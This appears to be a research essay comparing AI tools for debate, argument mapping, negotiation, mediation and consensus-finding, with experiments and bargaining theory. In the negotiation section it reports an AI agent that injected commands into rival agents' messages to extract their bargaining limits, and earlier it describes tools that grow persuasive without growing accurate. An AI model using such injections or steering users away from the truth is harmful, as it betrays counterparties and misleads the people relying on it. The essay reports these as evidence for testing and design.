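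| Experiment | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate was particularly good at keeping people from abandoning correct answers. Rahman and colleagues' mainstream participants switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. Sceptical participants improved by 7 points after debates and by 5 points with the single adviser, but the difference in their final accuracy could be due to chance.

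The comparison puts the single adviser at a disadvantage because it was wrong half the time, and few people would keep using a chatbot that unreliable. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that people ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it didn't. At those rates, an adviser that was right about 70% of the time would have led people to the truth as often as the debates did. So debate is most valuable on questions where nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, and those are the questions that supporters of argument mapping care about.

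Carro and colleagues' result also needs some caution, because the people who saw a debate had more room to improve. They started below the 50% they would have got by guessing, and about ten points below the people with a single adviser. The two groups' final scores differ by less than their changes in score do.

In another of their experiments, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They got 58.4% right, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from guessing. This matters for questions about AI's long-term future, where people would have to apply what they learned from answerable questions to unanswerable ones.

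Groups were more accurate when they voted. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while discussing the question after the debate did not improve it.

AI judges are less dependable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. In panels made up of copies of one model, a lone dissenting judge switched to the majority's answer 25.8% of the time when it was right and 17.7% of the time when it was wrong. In panels of different models, lone judges switched more often when they were wrong. A mapping tool that checks its work with several copies of itself could therefore replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

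### Neat maps and unused maps

The main objection to argument maps is that a tidy diagram can persuade people even when it is wrong. It looks thorough even if it leaves out the most important consideration, and a reader may not notice that the software invented a premise. Forethought warns that training a tool to give answers people find helpful could make it more persuasive without making it more accurate. This is one route to epistemic misalignment, in which a tool steers its users away from the truth undetected.

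Supporters can reply that fluent prose has the same problem and makes it harder to see. In a map, the premises are written down, so critics can deny a specific one. Finnveden has a better reply, which is to test different kinds of map on questions with known answers and keep the ones that make people more accurate. The debate experiments show that such tests are practical. But this reply assumes that a format that works on questions with known answers also works on questions without them, and the best evidence so far, Carro and colleagues' result on related questions, is inconclusive.

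The other half of the objection is that hardly anyone uses maps. Diagrams are common in textbooks on argument, but few people draw one before making a decision. The best answer is probably for software to build the map in the background, ask two people for a few probabilities and show them only the sub-claim that, if settled, would close most of the gap between their views. An AI might also take over the unpleasant part of disagreeing. According to *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people's inaccurate predictions*, people often avoid talking to those who disagree with them because it is socially and emotionally difficult, but a model that argues back can still improve their forecasts. An executive or a minister won't spend the 80 hours that the median sceptic spent on an adversarial collaboration, but might spend ten minutes answering questions like Ann and Ben's.

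## The case for negotiation and mediation tools first

Forecasts, fact-checks and argument maps can help people see a danger clearly, but rivals who agree about a danger may still fail to avoid it. Suppose two AI companies both believe that racing each other carries a 20% chance of disaster, and that both slowing down would cut it to 5%. If only one slows down, it falls behind, and the risk hardly falls because the other keeps racing. Both may therefore keep racing, and a better forecast would only confirm what they already believe.

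Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe how local incentives can keep groups from outcomes that would benefit everyone. Their example of such an outcome is AI development slow enough for people to be justifiably confident that it is safe. They hope automated negotiation could help companies and nations find alternatives to racing and commit to them. 80,000 Hours links such tools to cooperative AI, a research field that explores how AI could improve coordination. People who want to prioritize these tools think that rivals often lack a workable deal and that accurate beliefs alone won't give them one. How much a tool could help depends on why rivals fail to reach a deal.

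### Why rivals fight when a deal would suit both

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders ever go to war. Fighting destroys lives and resources, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on how to divide what is in dispute.

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take the whole territory, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1.

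- A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, so it prefers any deal that gives it more than 0.5.
- B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from fighting, so it prefers any deal that leaves it more than 0.3. That means any share for A below 0.7.

Any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better than war for both sides. In general, such deals range from p − c(A) to p + c(B), where p is A's chance of winning and c(A) and c(B) are each side's costs of fighting. The width of this range is the total cost of the war. If an AI race works similarly, rivals who learn that it is more dangerous than they thought have more deals to choose from, but they still have to agree on one.

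The argument assumes that the parties can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon thinks they usually can, by making side payments, linking the dispute to other issues or even holding lotteries, which Mafia bosses have apparently used to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems. That leaves two main explanations for why parties fight instead of settling: private information and the inability to commit.

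Each side may have **private information** about its own strength. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.75, while B thinks A's chance is 0.5. A then wants a share of at least 0.65, but B will give it at most 0.6, so no division satisfies both.

A war can start even if both sides agree about their relative strength. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that fighting would cost B 0.3 and a 40% chance that it would cost B only 0.1. If A demands 0.7, B gives in either way. If A demands 0.9, B gives in only if its costs are high. Since A expects 0.5 from a war, the demand for 0.9 gives it 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 on average. That is more than the 0.7 A could get for certain, so A has reason to make the larger demand despite the 40% chance of war.

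B could tell A that it isn't afraid to fight, but it would say so even if it were. In July 1914, Russia warned that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warnings had little effect on German leaders, whose foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Mobilising troops is more convincing because it is costly, but it also makes war more likely. Some secrets also lose their value once the other side knows them. In 1904, Japan couldn't show Russia how it planned to win without reducing its chances of winning.

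Deals can also fail when neither side has any secrets, because neither can commit to not attacking. Suppose a surprise attack by A would raise its chance of winning to 0.75, and one by B would lower A's chance to 0.45. A then needs at least 0.65 of the territory to refrain from attacking, but B will attack if A gets more than 0.55. Both would still rather split the territory than fight, but any split gives at least one of them a reason to launch a surprise attack.

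Shifts in power cause a similar problem. Suppose A and B divide the territory again every year for ten years, and full control is worth 1 point a year. Each side loses 1 point in a war, and the winner controls the territory for all the remaining years. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year and 0.9 from next year on.

- If B fights now, it expects 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 points.
- If B waits, fighting will no longer pay (0.1 × 9 − 1 = −0.1), so A can take everything from next year. Even if A hands over the whole territory this year, B gets only 1 point.

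A would promise B 3.5 points over the ten years, because that would leave A with 6.5 points, while a war would leave it with 5. But A will have no reason to keep the promise next year. B knows this, so it attacks now. In Fearon's account, a declining state like B fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear a later attack.

An essay on LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both explanations to states competing to build superintelligence. It concludes that the two create a significant risk of pre-emptive war, and that commitment problems contribute more to it. One remedy Fearon mentions is for the rising state to limit or hand over some of the sources of its new strength. A mediator could propose such terms, though someone would then have to check that the state kept to them.

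### What an AI mediator could add

A mediator can look for trades between issues that matter more to one side than to the other. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) staged arguments between a buyer and a seller about a basketball jersey. The buyer thinks the seller sent the wrong one, the seller thinks the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. Each side divides 100 points among the issues based on how much it cares about each one.

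| Issue | Buyer's points | Average seller's points |
|---|---|---|
| Getting, or not giving, a refund | 57 | 38.9 |
| Keeping, or removing, the buyer's review | 14 | 30.3 |
| Removing, or keeping, the seller's review | 16 | 15.7 |
| Receiving an apology | 13 | 15.1 |

An obvious compromise, a half refund with both reviews left up and no apologies, gives the buyer 42.5 points and the seller about 35. If the seller instead pays a full refund and both remove their reviews and apologise, the buyer gets 86 points and the seller about 45. Both do better because the buyer gets the full refund, which matters most to them, and the seller gets rid of a damaging review.

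This dispute has only 48 possible packages, so a patient person could go through them all. A peace treaty has far more. *Strategic Headwinds*, a project on the war in Ukraine by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists 20 items that an agreement might cover. If each item can be either included or left out, there are 1,048,576 possible treaties. A program could score them all in moments if it were given each side's preferences.

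The parties may be willing to tell a mediator things they wouldn't tell each other. If A says in confidence that it would accept 0.55, and B says it would go up to 0.65, the mediator can propose 0.6 without revealing either limit. A program could process the secrets and then delete them, which a human mediator can't do. But the parties would have to trust whoever runs it, and rival governments probably shouldn't trust today's systems with their most sensitive secrets.

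Speed matters most in a crisis. According to Fearon, the British foreign secretary may not have realized that he needed to warn Germany more strongly until 29 July 1914, when it was already harder for Austria and Germany to back down. A faster exchange of proposals might have helped, although Germany was also deliberately misleading Britain about its intentions.

### A limit on every mediator

The parties can mislead a mediator too. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this problem has no complete solution. In their model, a seller has one object and there is one possible buyer. Each privately knows what the object is worth to them, either can walk away, and no outsider contributes money. If the two ranges of possible values overlap, no procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

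In the standard example, each person's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Even the best procedure then produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. One such procedure is for both to write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. Self-interested traders can be expected to write:

seller's price = 2/3 × seller's value + 1/4

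buyer's price = 2/3 × buyer's value + 1/12

Suppose the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer. If both were honest, they would trade at 0.5 and each would gain 0.1. But the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade. Each was trying for a slightly better price, which is usually worth the risk of losing the deal.

The loss is easy to calculate. Let g be the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's. Its probability density is 1 − g, so the average gains are:

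if every worthwhile trade happens: ∫ g(1 − g) dg from 0 to 1 = 1/6

if only trades with g of at least 1/4 happen: ∫ g(1 − g) dg from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64

The best procedure therefore captures about 84% of the possible gains. It misses nearly half of the worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the smallest gains.

A cleverer AI can't do better under the same conditions, because the proof covers every possible procedure. An outside subsidy would solve the problem, but in this example it would have to average at least 1/6, which is as much as all the trades are worth.

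Changing the conditions is more promising. *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023) shows that people who know their own values only roughly have less to hide. In the same example, the right combination of rough estimates and trading rules captures about 97.5% of the gains. The paper also describes Gottardi and Mezzetti's "shuttle diplomacy" procedure, which can capture all of them. A mediator goes back and forth, telling each side a little more about what the deal is worth to it. The parties must not yet know what they want, and they must let the mediator decide what they learn. The first condition is plausible for a complicated treaty. An AI that could inspect each side's records in confidence might also do better, since the theorem assumes that nobody can check what the parties report.

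The theorem isn't a strong argument against building these tools, because human mediators face the same limit. Fearon cites it to support the idea that secrets are a bigger obstacle when the range of acceptable deals is narrow. This suggests that the tools, like human mediators, are more likely to succeed when both sides have a lot to gain.

### AI agents bargaining with each other

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of AI negotiators so far, an MIT-led competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI agents. Every agent bargained with every other agent in three scripted situations (the sale of a chair, a tenancy and a job offer), for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The organisers scored each agent on how much it won for itself, how much the two sides gained together, how the other side felt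 about the negotiation, and how quickly they finished.

Agents with warmer instructions earned more points overall in the tenancy and job scenarios, mainly because they reached more deals. When negotiations did end in a deal, however, warm agents won less for themselves and domineering ones won more. These results are correlations, and people chose what instructions to write, so something else about the warm instructions may explain part of the difference.

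The agent with the best overall results prepared thoroughly, following instructions to work out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating, and to keep this analysis secret. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint gains and the 93rd for its own.

The agent that won the most for itself slipped commands into its messages that made rival agents reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them for terms at least that good. It ranked in the bottom 4% when the other agents rated the experience afterwards. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now very outdated model, and newer models may be harder to fool. But a delegate that gives away a government's limits is worse than no delegate, so AI delegates need to be tested against this kind of attack before anyone uses them for serious negotiations.

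Businesses already pay for AI negotiators. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in 2022 Walmart began using a system from the company Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff couldn't have handled one by one. Commercial demand will probably keep improving agents that bargain for one side. A neutral mediator for governments has a much smaller market, so outside money and talent would probably speed up its development more than that of commercial agents.

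### AI as mediator in an angry dispute

Hale and Gratch used the jersey dispute to compare AI mediators with human ones. They recruited 164 people to play the seller, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. Some pairs had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, some had a human mediator recruited online, and some had none. After eight messages, either side could propose a deal or walk away.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
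|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human novice | 50 | 58.0% |

The AI group did best, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). A study would need more than 300 disputes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real gap as large as the one between the AI and human mediators.

The AI mediator had a clearer effect on negative emotion. In the sellers' messages, it fell from 0.24 just before the AI intervened to 0.18 just after, on a scale from 0 to 1. It didn't fall significantly with human mediators, or at the points in unmediated disputes where the AI would have intervened. A language model rated the emotions, and its ratings matched human ones moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear.

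The AI also suggested trades more often, at 38% of its opportunities to speak compared with 7% for the human mediators. The humans' suggestions were often vague, such as telling both sides they would have to compromise, while the AI proposed specific packages. When the two sides had very different priorities, pairs with an AI mediator seemed to gain more combined points than pairs with a human, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

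Professional mediators would probably have done better than the novices. A bigger reservation is that all the mediators could see how both sides had divided their 100 points, so they didn't have to win anyone's confidence or work out who was bluffing, the difficulties that Fearon's account and the theorem are about.

### What diplomats use so far

The CSIS project on Ukraine comes closest to an AI system for peace talks. WBGO (2025), a US public radio station, reports that researchers trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's position to find areas of agreement that might lead to a ceasefire. In the public version, the *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator*, users drag items into a draft treaty. The simulator shows whether Ukraine, Russia, the US and Europe support, oppose or might negotiate each item, and whether the whole draft meets each party's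 minimum.

CSIS's *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* compares the plan's terms with the items that experts on the war had previously considered plausible. This is a useful way to examine a plan, but a simulator that relies on published positions can't show what a government would really accept, because those positions are partly bluff. Benjamin Jensen, who directs the CSIS lab, also told WBGO that it is very hard to know why a model arrives at a particular answer.

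The United Nations mostly uses AI to keep up with information. UN DPPA, its department for political affairs and peacebuilding, trains its officers to use generative AI for conflict analysis and briefings, and is trying out other uses in mediation. In *From data to insight*, the UN envoy's office for Africa's Great Lakes region similarly aims to turn large numbers of reports and social media posts into timely analysis. Neither office is using an AI system to process both sides' confidential information and propose terms.

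Mediators seem to prefer AI that assists them over AI that replaces them. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, draws on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts, whose main worries about using AI were trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. The report recommends that AI only assist human mediators, and that the first pilot be a narrow tool for simulating scenarios. Starting with such a tool is sensible for now, but it would leave out the confidential exchange that gives an AI mediator much of its theoretical appeal.

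### From scripted bargains to states and AI companies

The finding that an AI can suggest good packages probably carries over best to diplomacy. Searching through combinations works the same way for a jersey as for a border, as long as the mediator knows what the parties want. That is harder to learn from governments, because their ministries disagree among themselves and few leaders could say how many points out of 100 they would give to a clause on inspections.

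The experiments provide the least evidence about commitment. States often break their promises, but the parties here had no chance to, because each negotiation ended with a deal and the scores depended on what they had agreed. If the essay on superintelligence is right that commitment is the larger problem, a mediator tested only in games like these has not been tested on the hardest part of an AI treaty.

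Agreements between AI companies may be easier to secure than agreements between states, because two companies in the same country can sign a contract that a court can enforce. But damages may not deter a company that expects to pull far ahead by breaking a deal, and a ruling could come too late to matter.

Negotiation tools therefore look most promising where secrecy is the main obstacle and someone can enforce the result. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest building benchmarks for them, which could show whether the tools also work in harder conditions. A good benchmark would hide each player's priorities from the mediator, let players lie about those priorities, and give them a chance to break the deal several rounds later, once one player has grown stronger.

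## The case for consensus-finding tools first

If two governments agreed to slow down AI development, billions of people would live with terms they had no part in negotiating. Many of them might reject even a sensible agreement, and a later government could win votes by abandoning it. People who want to accelerate consensus-finding tools first argue that public choices about AI need legitimacy as well as accuracy. A decision is legitimate in this sense if people accept that it was fairly made, even when they would have preferred another. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes the underlying theory that legitimacy comes from the quality of the reasoning that leads to a decision, and that counting preferences isn't enough.

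Polls mostly count preferences. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that public demand for AI regulation has surged, but that polls give only a broad idea of what people think of particular proposals. Citizens' assemblies reveal more because randomly chosen residents hear evidence and discuss it. But they are slow and expensive, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* points out that only a few dozen people can take part at once. If a thousand people each spoke for three minutes, one round of discussion would take 50 hours.

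Careful consultation can also take too long. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* gives the example of the US rules for allocating donated kidneys. A 20-year process, with many rounds of consultation with patients, doctors and others affected, led to a new formula that both patients and doctors praised.

Consensus-finding tools are meant to let many more people take part, much faster. Unlike negotiation tools, they look for statements that many people can endorse, so nobody has to reveal what they would give up.

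### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree. In the experiments, it usually worked with groups of five:

1. **Write opinions.** Each person spends five minutes privately answering a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
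2. **Draft candidates.** A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 possible group statements.
3. **Predict rankings.** A second model, trained on earlier participants' choices, predicts from each person's opinion how they would rank the drafts.
4. **Hold a simulated election.** The system combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the drafts in pairs. A draft that a majority prefers to each of the others wins. If no draft does, the rule uses the sizes of the majorities to choose one. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four winners.
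5. **Hold a real election.** The participants rank the four statements, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. **Criticise and revise.** Everyone privately writes what is wrong with the winner. The machine drafts new statements using the criticisms, and the participants vote again. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question, and the participants never talk to each other. The developers found that the simulated election contributed most to the machine's success. The election uses rankings because measuring strength of feeling would reward people for exaggerating.

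### Did it bring people together?

The experiments in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* had 5,734 participants in total, all from the UK. These are the main results:

| Test | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine against a human mediator | 439 | People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time |
| Revised statement against the original | 1,692 | People preferred the revised one 64–68% of the time |
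| Agreement before and after using the machine | 1,692 | Up by about 8 points |
| Agreement before and after only reading each other's opinions | 372 | No significant change |

"Agreement" here is the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A five-person group that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. An average rise of 8 points is therefore about the same as one person joining the majority in one in five groups. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. But in 60% of discussions, participants said their own view hadn't changed.

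The comparison with human mediators slightly favours the machine. The humans had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. Opinions seemed to converge about as much in the rounds where people preferred the human's statement, so the method may matter more than whether a human or the machine writes the text. The machine's clearest advantage is that it finishes in seconds.

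The developers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Agreement rose by a similar amount. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit didn't change.

Most of this evidence comes from the team that built the machine. In an independent test in Finland in spring 2026, about 400 university students discussed the use of AI in higher education. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes how the researchers separately varied whether AI helped the students learn about the subject and whether it helped combine their views. Unlike the DeepMind experiments, this design can separate the effects of each use on knowledge, attitudes and trust.

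### Polis and its opinion groups

Polis, an older open-source tool, handles much larger groups because each person has less to do. Participants post short statements and vote on other people's. The software then groups people who vote alike and reports which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them. Community Notes uses a similar principle of finding support across groups.

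Imagine a Polis discussion about AI in schools, with 800 people in one opinion group and 200 in another:

| Statement | Support in the large group | Support in the small group | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban chatbots from classrooms | 95% | 10% | 78% |
| Tell parents which AI tools a school uses | 75% | 70% | 74% |

The ban would win an ordinary vote, but Polis would rank the second statement higher as common ground because most people in both groups support it.

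Polis can process votes from thousands of people, but it doesn't interpret the reasons they give, and it can't combine two statements into a better one. Language models can do both. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so it explores having AI representatives deliberate on their behalf, though this would give up much of the personal involvement that is supposed to make the result legitimate.

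### A short list instead of one statement

Some disagreements are too deep for a single statement to represent everyone. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that uses a language model to write a short list of statements, which may contradict each other but together represent the whole range of opinion.

The method guarantees a property called balanced justified representation. It matches each of n people to one of k statements, with about n/k people per statement. A list of statements lacks this property if at least n/k people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, while each of them rates their own matched statement below that level.

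In an invented example, there are 12 people and a list of three statements, so any group of four can have a claim to one of them. Each person rates how well a statement captures their view, from 0 to 6.

| Statement | Four people who want strict rules | Four who want moderate rules | Four who oppose licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| License every AI developer | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| License only the largest developers | 4 | 6 | 1 |
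| Publish the terms of every licence | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| No licences, but make companies pay for harm | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| AI should benefit everyone | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first three statements have the highest average ratings, and all of them assume that licences are a good idea. The four opponents would give their matched statement at most a 1, although they all give the fourth statement a 5. The guarantee rules out a list of the first three statements. If only three people opposed licences, they would be too few to have a claim under it.

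Fish and colleagues' procedure builds the list one statement at a time. It finds the statement that any group of four people would all rate most highly, assigns it to them, and repeats the process with the people who remain. Here it could start by assigning "License every AI developer" to the first four people. It would then assign "License only the largest developers" to the next four, and the opponents would get the statement about paying for harm. Everyone ends up with a statement they rate 5 or 6.

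The same table shows how much a tool's choice of a single statement depends on its rule. A majority vote would choose licences for the largest developers, which eight of the 12 people prefer to any single alternative. A rule that keeps the least satisfied person as happy as possible would choose "AI should benefit everyone".

In a trial on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues used the opinions of 100 Americans to produce five statements. They then matched each of another 100 people to one of the statements, and 84 said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one felt less than "well" represented.

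The guarantee assumes that the language model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly. In practice, when two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. A follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), proves that a weaker guarantee holds when the predictions contain errors. It also divides the length of the list in proportion to how many people hold each view, because equal space could mislead readers. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite view, the majority view gets nine-tenths of the words.

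### What governments did with the results

The best-documented recent case is Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green. From 14 February to 17 March 2025, the county asked people what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years. According to Apolitical, residents used Polis to vote on ideas, and Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, then used the Gemini model to sort the ideas by theme and measure agreement.

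Government Technology reports that 7,890 residents took part and voted more than a million times. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* counts 3,940 ideas. The average participant therefore cast roughly 130 votes, covering only about 3% of the ideas. The head of the county government told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting might attract 23 people, 20 of them unhappy.

MIT Technology Review (2025) wrote that the real test was whether the government would act on the results. So far the county has used them for planning. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) describes a report covering 12 topics and 70 subtopics, and eight volunteer groups that met monthly and submitted recommendations. This is more than many consultations achieve, but a plan for 2050 can include popular ideas that have not yet been funded.

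Other governments have used similar tools. According to Boehmer and colleagues, Polis has informed national policy in Taiwan and Australia, and the United Nations has used a related system, Remesh, in peacebuilding. Weinberg adds that the first online deliberation in California's Engaged California programme was about rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land.

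Exercises on AI itself have mostly dealt with how chatbots should behave. Boehmer and colleagues describe a generative social choice pilot in which hundreds of people gave views on how far chatbots should adapt to users. Weinberg mentions the Collective Intelligence Project's "alignment assemblies" and Anthropic's experiments with using public input to write principles for its models, and calls them promising but early. None of these settled a law or a treaty.

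Weinberg thinks the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist, but governments lack the staff, purchasing rules and auditing skills to use them well. If so, another consensus-finding program would make the benefits arrive only slightly sooner. Money would do more good paying for independent testing, or for public officials who know how to run a deliberation and have a duty to respond to it.

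### Would people accept the result?

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it, especially those already sceptical of AI. This reluctance could badly distort an assembly on AI policy, because the people most worried about AI might stay away.

Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) worry more about what happens to those who do take part. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, they argue that assemblies teach people to listen, tolerate conflict and reach a judgement together, and that a machine which writes the consensus for them takes away that practice. They prefer tools that translate, or that point out a strong objection the group has ignored. The Habermas Machine's developers accept that people who never meet may not build trust or empathy, but consider it an open question whether a group needs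 these to produce a good proposal and stick to it.

Even face-to-face assemblies may do little for public trust. Welp (2026) argues in *Why citizens' assemblies can't tackle populism* that they are not a way to restore it. Her argument should temper the highest hopes for consensus-finding tools, since a resident who wasn't among the few dozen people in the room may see no reason to trust those who were. Wider participation might help, but even the Kentucky exercise reached only about 10% of Bowling Green's residents, according to PBS.

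### Bland agreement

The evidence from small groups doesn't support the concern that a tool that rewards agreement could learn to write empty statements nobody objects to. Independent raters found the Habermas Machine's statements more informative than the human mediators', and the statements averaged 126 words, which leaves room for some substance. The shifts in opinion on prisons and asylum also suggest that participants were discussing real disagreements.

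The developers warn that extending the process to large groups could produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, combining those statements ten at a time, and then combining the ten results. Participants could check the text at every stage, but each stage could also remove a little more detail, so the idea needs testing.

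Sometimes participants choose safe subjects themselves. More than 2,000 people in Bowling Green took part in an earlier Polis discussion. *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report* says that some statements concerned immigration and LGBTQ rights, but people mostly wanted to talk about things they agreed on, such as traffic and job training. That is useful to a city council but would be much less useful to a government deciding whether to ban a dangerous kind of AI. A short list of opposing statements would probably help that government more than a consensus.

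### Minority views

The Habermas Machine did fairly well at including minorities. People in the minority made up 29% of divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the criticism round seems to help them.

These are averages, however. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Schulze method can still override a minority in a particular case. For example, if seven people out of ten rank a harsh statement first among ten drafts and the other three rank it last, the harsh statement wins.

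Chooi and colleagues propose a "proportional veto", under which 30% of the people can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. The three people in the example prefer the nine other drafts, 90% of the total, to the harsh one, so they can block it. A developer could add this rule to the Habermas Machine without retraining its language models.

Ordinary AI summaries have no such protection. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models and found that their summaries represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for a question about tariffs, but about 0.02 for one about how AI changes people's lives. Randomly chosen groups showed almost no gap. The exact sizes are uncertain because the scores came from a program that agreed only moderately with human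 raters. But the bias appeared in every model when people said for themselves whether their opinion was unusual.

The objection is therefore right about plain summaries, though the measured effect is small. A small average gap can still hide the loss of an important point. Weinberg gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of which warn about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. In the summary, those warnings appear under "community impact". Weinberg suggests showing people how the system classified their comments and letting them correct it.

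Some designers side with the majority on purpose. The system in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) counts how many people agree and disagree, and instructs the model to respect the majority's decision. That can be a reasonable way to decide, but calling the result a consensus is misleading.

### Agreement on something false

The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine doesn't inform participants either; it only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. If all five members of a group believe that a certain safety test catches every dangerous model, the machine will probably write a clear and popular statement saying so. The online assembly also left out the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally hears.

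Supporters reply that the machine should be one part of a longer process that includes experts and balanced briefings. An AI system could also answer participants' factual questions before they write their opinions. These are sensible additions, but the published experiments measured endorsement, perceived quality and changes of opinion, without scoring the group's conclusions against known answers. Discussion didn't make groups more accurate in the debate experiments described earlier, which gives some reason for doubt.

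Supporters have done least to answer this objection. Researchers could test it fairly cheaply by giving groups questions with known answers, including some that most people get wrong, and checking whether the machine's statement is more accurate than a simple vote. Until someone does that, the tools are better suited to questions of value, such as how much risk people would accept in return for faster medical progress, than to estimating the risk.

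## Whether to prefer what can be measured or what is neglected

Anyone can look up how accurate an AI forecaster has been, but nobody knows how often a consensus-finding tool leads a group to a false conclusion. This difference gives a funder reasons both for and against choosing forecasting first. Developers can tell whether each change improves a forecasting system, and users have a reason to trust it. But the same accuracy scores attract companies and traders, so forecasting systems will probably improve without the funder's help. That help matters more for argument mapping, though its effect there is much harder to measure.

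This trade-off is only a tendency. Research synthesis tools are fairly hard to check, yet the market for them is crowded because doctors and scientists want to save time. Conversely, a forecast of next month's malaria cases in one district is easy to score, but no trader will pay for it.

### Why checkable skills improve first

Much of the pattern comes from reinforcement learning. Developers have a model try a problem many times and score every attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. In programming and mathematics, software can do the scoring. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new direction for research, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

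A reliable score lets a developer turn computing power into correct answers. Suppose one attempt in ten solves a problem, and a program can recognise a correct solution. If the model makes ten attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With thirty attempts, it is about 96%. The developer can then train the model on the correct answers so that it starts from a higher success rate next time.

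Coefficient Giving expects AI companies to keep focusing on tasks that are easy to measure and clearly valuable. Scores also help companies sell their products, because a customer can quickly compare the track records of two forecasting systems but has no similarly quick way to compare two argument maps.

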